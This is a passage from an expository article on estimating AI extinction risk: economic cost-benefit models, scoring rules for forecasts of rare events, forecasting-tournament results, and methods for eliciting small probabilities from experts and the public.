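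Preventing one catastrophe also achieves less if another is likely to follow. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme that cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% could save lives for as little as about 13 cents per year of life. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% a century and assumes that the programme reduces the biological risk only in this century, which raises the cost to $250 per year of life. That is more than the $100 or so he gives for the best global health charities, but far less than the tens of thousands of dollars at which many governments value a year of life.

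This objection is weaker for a danger that makes up most of the total risk. In the simple model, removing a fraction f of one danger gains f × v multiplied by that danger's share of the total risk. Ord puts the total risk by 2100 at about 17% and attributes about 10 percentage points of it to AI. On those figures, removing a tenth of the AI risk gains about 0.06v, compared with 0.1v if AI were the only danger.

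Thorstad's remaining objection is that estimates of an immense future usually assume humanity will stay near the largest population its territory can support. William MacAskill estimated 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives by assuming 10 billion people a century on Earth for 500 million years. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then fall. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if women go on to have 1.66 children each on average, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

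The philosopher Richard Chappell doubts that standard population models can be extended past the invention of artificial wombs. He is right that a projection over many centuries can't account for such inventions. But this only makes the future population more uncertain, and doesn't show that the population will be enormous.

### Counting people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use is enough to justify spending much more to guard against catastrophes, without appealing to the immense future that could be lost. They think democratic governments can't base policy on that appeal, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation.

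Jones applies this kind of analysis to AI. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations, and assumes that:

- AI has a single 1% chance of killing everyone, ten years from now;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of GDP. Jones compares this with the COVID pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity in response to a death rate of about 0.3%. He adds that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

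Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was to spend nothing. With his other main assumptions unchanged, the best policy under his equation is to spend nothing once the risk is below about 0.24%. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 5% of the removable risk instead of 50%, that threshold rises to about 3.2%. The effectiveness of spending therefore matters as much as the probability of extinction, and Jones had no data on it, so he tried values across almost the whole possible range.

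### When the benefits of AI count too

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI, while Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether anyone should build it. Their planner chooses for all of humanity between two worlds. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI runs the economy and consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies at the start. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year, so welfare a century from now counts for about 5% as much as welfare today, and welfare in the very distant future hardly counts.

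If W₀ is the total welfare in the world without an AI takeover and W₁ is the total in the AI-run world when people survive, the largest acceptable risk p satisfies

(1 − p) × W₁ = W₀

The answer depends enormously on θ, which measures aversion to risk, like η in Weitzman's theorem.

| Aversion to risk, θ | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
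| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling. People who already live well are close to it, so even enormous wealth would add little to their welfare, while extinction would eliminate all of it. Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic. But even when θ is 1, and the planner would accept a 45% risk, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction while keeping the same fast growth.

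The 0.28% figure also depends on how good life is today. The model gives life at bare subsistence a value of zero, and the published results fit its equations only if people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At 50 times that level, the same equations would make a risk of about 9% acceptable.

In Bostrom's simplest model, which counts only people now alive, risks of up to about 97% are acceptable. This differs from Growiec and Prettner's result mainly because Bostrom assumed superintelligence would let people live for about 1,400 years, while their main comparison includes no reduction in ordinary deaths. Jones also found, in an earlier paper, that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI makes people live longer. Leaving out future generations can strengthen the case for building AI quickly, because people who die before it arrives miss the benefits.

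### What anyone could measure

| Input | Needed to argue from an immense future? | Needed to argue from people now alive? | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction this century | Only if it differs from the later risk | Yes | Not directly |
| How much an action lowers that probability | Yes | Yes | Only its effect on possible precursors |
| Risk in later centuries | Yes | No | Not in time to help |
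| Number of future people | Yes | No | Only recent trends in births and deaths |
| Moral weight of future people | Yes | No | No, though surveys can record opinions |
| What people would pay for their own safety | No | Yes | Yes, from their choices about small risks |
| Benefits of AI to people now alive | Hardly | Yes, when deciding whether or when to build it | Partly, as AI spreads |

The argument about people now alive has more measurable inputs, but it still depends on how much an action changes the probability of extinction. For a government, that change could be fairly large, like the third of a percentage point in Jones's main calculation. For a single donor, it is likely to be tiny. A $1 million research grant that lowered the risk by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, worth $80 million at the US valuation, so it would be an excellent use of money even if future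 people counted for nothing. No experiment could detect such a small change, so the donor would have to rely on a model that links the research to the risk.

The argument based on people now alive can work with much lower probabilities than Price had in mind. In Jones's model, even a 0.5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year. A one-in-a-million risk would justify no spending in that model unless spending were vastly more effective than he assumes, and anyone who still wanted a large programme would have to appeal to future generations.

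## Whether skill at forecasting rare events can be checked

Under Jones's model, a government should spend heavily to reduce a 1% risk of extinction and nothing to reduce a one-in-a-million risk, so if reputable forecasters give it both figures, it would want to know whose record is better. Forecasts of extinction can't provide that record, because they can be scored only if people survive, and then the lowest probability always scores best. A record on other rare events might help, although Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that it could not expose a forecaster who exaggerates. That calculation relies on an assumption that most forecasting tournaments do not meet.

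### Two ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast after the outcome is known. The most common ones are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, the penalties are:

| Rule | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − f)² | f² |
| Logarithmic | −ln f | −ln(1 − f) |

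Lower is better under both rules. Some authors reverse the signs or double the Brier score, which makes no difference to who comes first. For forecasts of 1% and one in a million, the penalties are:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 0.999998 | 0.000000000001 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

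If the event does not happen, the two forecasters score almost the same under either rule. If it does happen, the forecaster who said one in a million does only 0.02 worse on the Brier score, despite having called the event 10,000 times less likely than the other forecaster did. On the logarithmic score the difference is 9.2, and about 900 further events would have to fail to happen before that forecaster caught up. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, thinks the infinite logarithmic penalty for a mistaken forecast of zero is sometimes fair, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome is bankrupt and cannot bet again.

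Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the lowest average penalty by reporting what they believe. If the true probability is p, the average Brier penalty is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. The penalty depends only on the distance between f and p, so it is 0.0001 whether the forecast is 1% and the truth is one in a million, or the other way round. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is about 0.01 for the overestimate and about 0.08 for the underestimate. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) notes that on the Brier score a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. It suggests that the logarithmic score may suit earthquake alarms better, because false reassurance can lead to deaths.

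A good overall Brier score is poor evidence of skill with rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly, but can only say 50% on the other questions, averages about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but does moderately well on the other questions gets a better score of about 0.1 (lower is better).

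Good calibration does not establish skill either. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) describes two weathermen in a place where it rains on half of all days. One gives a 50% chance of rain every day, while the other gives either 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first weatherman's forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Similarly, someone could give a 1% probability to every alarming possibility and be calibrated if 1% of them came true, without any idea which ones were dangerous.

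### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G is wrong on one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of doing better than G on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score.

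In this example F and G answer different questions, so luck affects each score separately. Someone who correctly gives an event a 90% chance gets a logarithmic penalty of 0.1 if it happens and 2.3 if it does not. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. This noise has to average out before G's tiny disadvantage becomes visible.

Tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions. F and G would then get the same penalty on every question with a true probability of 1% or more, so those questions would add no noise to the comparison. The following calculation for shared questions is this reference's own. It uses the logarithmic score, and q is G's minimum forecast of 1%.

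1. On a question whose true probability p is below q, F says p and G says q. If the event does not happen, G's penalty is larger by about q − p. If it happens, F's penalty is larger by ln(q/p).
2. On average, G therefore does worse on that question by about q − p − p × ln(q/p).
3. Averaging over all the questions, including the 99% on which F and G agree, gives a gap of q²/2 − q²/4 = q²/4 per question.
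4. The variance of the difference comes almost entirely from the rare events that do happen. It is also about q²/4 per question.
5. After N questions, F's expected lead is N × q²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × q/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so N = 1.645² × 4/q², or about 108,000.

Sharing the questions thus reduces the number required from a hundred million to roughly 100,000. With the Brier score, the gap is q³/3 and the variance is q⁴/3, and by the same method sharing reduces the number from a trillion to about 81,000. The choice of rule therefore makes little difference when the questions are shared.

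Most of those questions are wasted, because F and G disagree on only one in a hundred. If every question had a true probability below 1%, the gap and the variance would both be q/4, and roughly 1,000 questions would be enough. Organisers can't know the true probabilities, but they could pick events that almost everyone considers very unlikely. A thousand questions is a lot for a person to answer but still feasible, so exaggeration on G's scale is detectable in principle.

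Smaller errors are much harder to detect, even with shared questions. Serafini and colleagues compare two earthquake forecasts over 10,000 cases. One gives each case a 1 in 1,000 chance and the other 1 in 3,000, so they predict about ten and three earthquakes respectively. If the higher forecast is exactly right, the logarithmic score still has a 70% chance of failing to separate them with 95% confidence, and the Brier score has a 79% chance. If the lower forecast is right, the chance is about 85% with either score. Separating one in a million from one in three million equally well would take a thousand times as many cases.

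### When nothing happens

A simpler test needs no scoring rule. If n independent events each have probability p, the chance that none happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 299 independent events at 1% each, this is just under 5%, so if a forecaster gives each event 1% and none happens, the record counts against the 1% forecasts at the usual 95% level.

| Probability given to each event | Events that must all fail to happen to count against it |
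|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

This test can expose a habit of assigning 1% to events that almost never happen. It can't show that one in a million was the right figure, because someone who said 1 in 10,000 would also expect none of the 299 events to happen. A single occurrence would be much more informative, because if each event had a one-in-a-million chance, the probability of seeing even one would be only 0.03%. One occurrence can therefore reveal that forecasts are far too low, but it takes many events that don't happen to reveal that forecasts are too high.

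The figure of 299 assumes that the events are independent. If they came in groups of ten that either all happened or all didn't, there would be only about 30 independent chances. With a 1% probability for each group, the probability that no event happened would be 74%, so a record with no events would be little evidence against the forecaster. Wars, bank failures and epidemics often cluster like this.

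Checking this skill also requires fixing the list of events in advance. A critic who collected only failed warnings afterwards could make any pessimist look foolish. In public debate, people often make the opposite selection by remembering who predicted the last crash or disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that judging forecasters only on cases where something extreme happened encourages them to overstate the probability of extreme events.

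The biggest assumption is that skill on other rare events carries over to AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. A record on earthquakes and coups could show that a forecaster uses "1%" carefully, but estimating AI risk requires judging whether people could control a kind of system that does not yet exist, and the same forecaster could be poor at that. This objection applies however many questions it takes to tell F from G, so the smaller numbers above do not weaken it.

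### Rare events in simulated worlds

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, simulate rare events because real ones are scarce. They ran 15 cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity, paused each city twice, and replayed what followed each pause 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster occurs in 15 of the 1,000 replays, its probability is about 1.5%. A forecast can then be compared with a close estimate of the probability instead of a single outcome, which removes most of the luck from the comparison.

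Lee and colleagues gave 24 AI language models written reports on cities and asked them about each city's future. On the 940 questions where the true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, every model's forecasts were too high on average. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. No model did as well as a rule of always forecasting 5%, although that rule relies on knowledge of how the questions were chosen.

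The models' exaggeration may be partly an effect of the method. Lee and colleagues selected these questions because the replays showed a low probability, and they gave the models only a report, not the full state of the game. Suppose a report is equally likely to describe a city with a 1% risk of disaster or one with a 19% risk. A sensible forecaster would say 10% in both cases, but anyone who looked only at the safer cities would conclude that the forecaster exaggerated tenfold. Lee and colleagues also ran the models with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, and found that the size of the bias depended on how they asked the questions. The results show that exaggeration can be measured where the true probabilities are available, but they don't show that human forecasters exaggerate the risk from AI.

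When the questions were about quantities, the models' forecasts were too low instead. In a strategy game based on *Civilization*, the models had to name a level that the outcome should exceed no more than 25% of the time, but the outcome exceeded it 56% of the time for forecasts 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles outbreaks in the United States, where cases exceeded the level 82% of the time at 20 weeks. A forecaster can overstate the chance of a rare event while underestimating how far something will grow, and a forecast of AI catastrophe involves both kinds of judgement.

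### The tournament's first results

The closest thing to a check on people who forecast AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise where estimates of extinction risk from AI varied widely. The 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

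Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

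| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
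| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are not independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all the scores at once. Multiplying down each column as if they were independent makes the four together about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence for the experts. If the four effectively count as a single result, the ratio is closer to 2.5 or 3.

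Judging the two groups on these four questions alone would also repeat the mistake described in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, since it would favour anyone who always expects rapid change. Superforecasters made larger errors on AI, but they were no less accurate than the experts over all 38 questions. Participants were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

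However, superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress on benchmarks. These two results are a good reason to distrust low forecasts of AI capabilities, but a weaker reason to raise an estimate of the probability of extinction, which also depends on whether people can control more capable systems. None of the four milestones tested that control.

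Individual participants also failed to beat either of two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who assumes that nothing unusual will happen does well over three uneventful years, but would be unprepared for a catastrophe. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change method, though not the trend method.

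### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

Hickman argues that people should pay attention to who is consistently wrong about short-range AI questions. Someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress probably has a poor model of it, and may deserve less trust when they call the danger hype. If accurate forecasters tended to share one view of extinction risk, that would be some evidence for it.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who were more accurate on short-range questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

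This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because 38 questions measure individual skill poorly. MacKay shows that if two forecasters answer the same N questions and their probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores is at most

δ / √N

With a typical difference of 0.1 and 38 questions, a lead of less than about 0.03 could easily be luck. MacKay won his department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he was probably lucky. If the accuracy rankings in the 38-question tournament contain this much luck, they could hide a real link between skill and beliefs about risk. Its questions also ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, so someone with unusual insight into AI would not necessarily have scored well overall.

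### Longer horizons and other fields

The best evidence that people can forecast world events comes from much shorter horizons. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, made over three years in seasons of about nine months. Participants were overconfident by only about 3%, and training combined with teamwork reduced this to 1%. Most of the overconfidence was in the most confident forecasts, which suggests events people thought nearly impossible happened somewhat more often than they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of AI extinction have the opposite bias and overestimate a rare event.

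Moore and colleagues contrast these results with Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, who were persistently overconfident. People forecasting outside their own fields were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise. Good forecasting may therefore depend more on general habits than on specialist knowledge, which would make it easier to transfer the skill to new subjects. The result could also mean that nobody in a field knew much that was useful for prediction. The experts in Tetlock's study had no training in probability, had little reward for accuracy and didn't get quick, clear feedback, which forecasters of AI extinction can't get either.

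The wording of a question can bias even practised forecasters. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines forecasts by 202 Metaculus users and separates events tied to a fixed date from events that could happen at any time before a deadline. The forecasts for fixed dates were almost perfectly calibrated, and 23.2% of the events given a 25% probability happened. Only 17.1% of the deadline events given that probability happened. Forecasts of extinction "by 2100" have a deadline, so they may also be too high. But if forecasts of small probabilities were too high by the same proportion, the correction would only reduce 1% to about 0.7%, which hardly matters in a disagreement between 1% and one in a million.

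None of this evidence covers rare events decades away. Lee and colleagues note that tournaments have not yet been able to assess accuracy on unlikely long-run risks. Organisers can avoid waiting for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, but this measures agreement, which may not reflect accuracy. In the simulated worlds, the models' error on questions about quantities grew with distance, rising by almost 80% between three and ten game years ahead in the city simulator and more than doubling over the longest stretch of the strategy game.

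The tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If he does not, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, so the result will do little to distinguish the two groups' records.

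## How experts are asked for small probabilities

Someone who says that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction may mean one chance in a hundred or just "very unlikely". The difference matters when calculating an expected loss, which is proportional to the probability. How researchers ask for a small probability can therefore change the result as much as which experts they ask.

### Distortions near zero

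People usually overestimate small shares and small chances. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) reproduces a YouGov survey in which people guessed how common various groups are. About 1% of people have a household income above $500,000, but the median guess was 19% and the average was 26%. People tend to underestimate very large shares, however.

One simple model of this shrinkage multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant:

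ln(stated odds) = k × ln(true odds)

A k of 0.32 turns 1% into the survey's 19%. It also turns 10% into 33%, and one in a million into 1.2%. If the same shrinkage affected forecasts of extinction, a person who sensed that the risk was one in a million would say about 1%. We can't tell from guesses about incomes whether extinction forecasts shrink this way, and trained forecasters may shrink their answers much less.

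Round numbers cause a separate problem. Someone who thinks a risk is 1 in 25,000 but has to answer in whole percentages must say 0% or 1%, which either eliminates the risk or multiplies it by 250. Many people also say 50% to mean they have no idea. People give 0%, 50% and 100% less often when they mark a point on a line instead of typing a number.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that people give too much weight to tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them, and otherwise often ignore them. An unlikely event can also seem more likely when it is easy to imagine. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. A vivid story about how AI kills everyone could raise a forecast in the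 same way without adding any evidence.

Breaking an event into parts can raise or lower people's estimates of its probability. People may judge a set of outcomes less likely than the outcomes that make it up. For example, they may rate war in the next three years as less likely than war in one of those years. But people who are told the small probability of each cause tend to find the overall outcome less likely than people who are told only the total.

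What people say about a rare danger can also conflict with what they do. In *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, people thought the risk of a suicide bombing had fallen just after one had happened, but they behaved more cautiously. Researchers studying extinction risk have little behaviour to observe, so they rely heavily on the estimates people give when asked.

### One sample, two answers

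A public survey run alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most striking evidence that the method matters. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that finds survey participants. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams. The institute first asked them for percentages, as it had asked the tournament's forecasters.

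In a follow-up, the same sample answered a different question. They first read ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then filled in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as 1 in X, after examples |
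|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With 8 billion people alive, those risks amount to 160 million and about 270 expected deaths, respectively.

The second answer may not be closer to what people believed. They had just read that a newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president, and the typical respondent then rated human extinction this century as even less likely. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further test in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When researchers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have had no good sense of scale, or they may have meant that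 the risk was as small as anything on the list.

The survey also changed the examples and the answer format at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) separates their effects for more familiar hazards. In its three experiments, people gave very different estimates depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Seeing comparison risks did not reduce that difference, but it did reduce the most extreme overestimates of rare events. Both changes could therefore have lowered the survey's answers about extinction.

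It is unclear how far the result applies to experts. Karger said in 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect could be much smaller than a factor of 600,000 and still be enormous. A hundredfold reduction from the new format would lower the experts' median from 3% to 0.03%.

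Intelligent people with relevant jobs can use these numbers loosely. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and human extinction. Asked whether she meant the chance was zero, she said, in his paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

### The later project on low probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute then started a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, to find out which ways of asking people for small probabilities get the most accurate answers. It uses questions with known answers, such as the chance of being killed by lightning or by a falling fridge. Karger said in 2024 that some methods had done better than others, but that the data came from only a few hundred people and the pattern might not last.

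He demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first guessed that an American has less than a 1 in a million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. After he told her that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000. Telling someone the probability of another rare event can raise their estimate as well as lower it, although one guess from one person is only an illustration.

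Lightning deaths have a long record, unlike extinction. Karger suggests moving gradually to harder questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the risk. If a method kept its advantage as the questions became harder, that would be some reason to use it for AI.

### Formats for small numbers

Odds such as "1 in X" let people express tiny chances without counting zeros after a decimal point. But people can judge the same probability differently depending on the numbers used to express it. In experiments by Denes-Raj and colleagues, people judged an event less likely at 1 in 20 than at 10 in 200.

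A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same amount of space. The physicist David Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, proposed one for explaining risks to the public. An event with probability p has the value

IS = −log₁₀(p)

An event that is certain to happen scores 0, having a birthday tomorrow scores 2.6, and being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4. Scores for independent events add up, so being struck by lightning on one's birthday scores 8.0, about the same as winning the Powerball jackpot. On this scale, the public's two median estimates for extinction from AI are 1.7 and 7.5.

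The scale is logarithmic and includes a ladder of familiar risks, so people can compare an unfamiliar danger with ones they know. But a new scale can itself distort people's answers. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) asked people how likely one sentence was to be true given another, using a slider with finer steps near 0% and 100%. In pilot tests, people who thought an event slightly less likely than not often chose a much lower probability, because a small movement near the middle of such a slider changes the probability a lot. A researcher can avoid the slider by first asking which power of ten the risk is nearest to, then asking for a more exact figure.

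In a comparison lottery, people choose between a bet on an event and a bet with known odds. A choice between AI and a random device could measure a credence in extinction this way. A method named after the economist Edi Karni adds a reward for honesty. The person states a probability q for the event, and the experimenter draws a random number r between 0 and 1. When r is below q, the person wins a prize if the event happens. Otherwise, they win the prize with probability r.

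Honesty is the best policy, but for rare events the reward for it is tiny. If someone believes the probability is p and states a higher q, they lose on average

(q − p)² / 2

of the prize. A person who believes one in a million but says 1% loses half a cent on a $100 prize. Drawing r from between 0% and 2% would raise that to 25 cents, but it would also tell people what size of answer the experimenter expects. The method is confusing, too. Schlag and Tremewan found that it led people with lower cognitive ability to say 50% by mistake, and that a simpler method based on frequencies did not.

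*Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2024) describes a method that uses choices between bets to find the range of probabilities a person has in mind, and that rewards honest choices. In three experiments, the ranges changed with how much information people had and which outcome it favoured. The method could help someone who thinks a single number would be misleading, but real rewards still require events whose outcomes become known.

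A different approach fixes the probability and asks for the outcome, which is called a quantile. For example, a researcher asks for the exchange rate that a currency has a 5% chance of closing below, rather than the chance that it closes below 80 to the dollar. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats with 1,147 people over seven surveys. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities. Quantiles therefore seem better for finding consistently accurate forecasters, although some participants misunderstood them and gave a higher value for the 25% quantile than for the 50% quantile.

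For existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend a version of this method that gives forecasters probabilities of 25%, 1% and 0.1% and asks how many deaths from some cause would be that likely. Forecasters are then not tempted to write a round percentage. But the lowest quantile Zhu and colleagues asked for was 5%, so their results don't show that people can tell a 1% outcome from a 0.1% one.

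### Protocols for groups

Researchers who question several experts also have to decide when to let them talk to each other. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding, but it can make everyone follow the most confident speaker.

| Protocol | What the experts do | How the group's answer is reached |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Give anonymous estimates and reasons, read a summary of the others' answers, and revise over several rounds | Usually the median of the last round |
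| Sheffield | Write down private judgements, then discuss them with a facilitator | The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion |
| IDEA | Investigate alone, discuss the differences, and make a second private estimate | An average of the second estimates |
| Cooke's classical model | Answer test questions as well as the questions of interest | An average weighted by performance on the test |

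IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts give their final estimates privately, so nobody has to give in to the group. In the Sheffield framework, experts look for one distribution they can all accept as a fair summary, even if it matches nobody's own opinion. This is useful to an official who needs a single input for a model, but in a dispute about whether AI will kill everyone, there may be no distribution that both sides would accept as impartial.

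In clinical trials, researchers often use experts' judgements to supplement scarce data. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) found that experts who misread the question or the evidence can cause major discrepancies, and that few teams repeated the exercise with a second group, usually because that would take too many resources. Without a second group, researchers can't tell how much the answer depends on which experts they chose. AI forecasts have the same weakness, and in a small field with strong factions, the choice of experts could affect the answer more than the protocol does.

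### A small example of Cooke's model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed his model for engineering and environmental dangers that lack good data. Experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a set of test quantities whose true values only the analyst knows. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest.

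Suppose Eva and Frank each answer ten questions.

| | Below the 5% quantile | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Eva | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Frank | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

1. For each expert, let sᵢ be the share of true values in range i and pᵢ the expected share. The mismatch is I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), which comes to 0.044 for Eva and 0.53 for Frank.
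2. Multiply I by twice the number of questions and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the approximate chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly. It is 0.83 for Eva and 0.014 for Frank, and these are their calibration scores.
3. Give each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Say that Eva scores 1 and Frank scores 2.
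4. Multiply the two scores. Eva's weight is 0.83 and Frank's is 0.028, so Eva gets 97% of the total and Frank gets 3%.

If Eva then gives some AI disaster a 1% chance and Frank gives it 20%, the weighted average is 1.6%. Equal weights would give 10.5%. Cooke's model also allows the analyst to ignore anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.05 would exclude Frank.

The weights can depend on very few answers. If one of the values below Frank's lowest quantile had fallen just above it, and one of those above his highest had fallen just below, his calibration score would be 0.31. He would get 43% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be about 9%. Using more test questions makes such swings less likely.

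Good test questions are hard to write for AI catastrophe. The analyst must know the answer and the experts must not, and answering should take the same skill as answering the question of interest. An analyst could ask about benchmark scores or the price of computing power, but specialists may already know the answers, and these questions test knowledge of what AI can do rather than of whether people could control it. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that calibration on ordinary questions is a poor guide to calibration on rare events.

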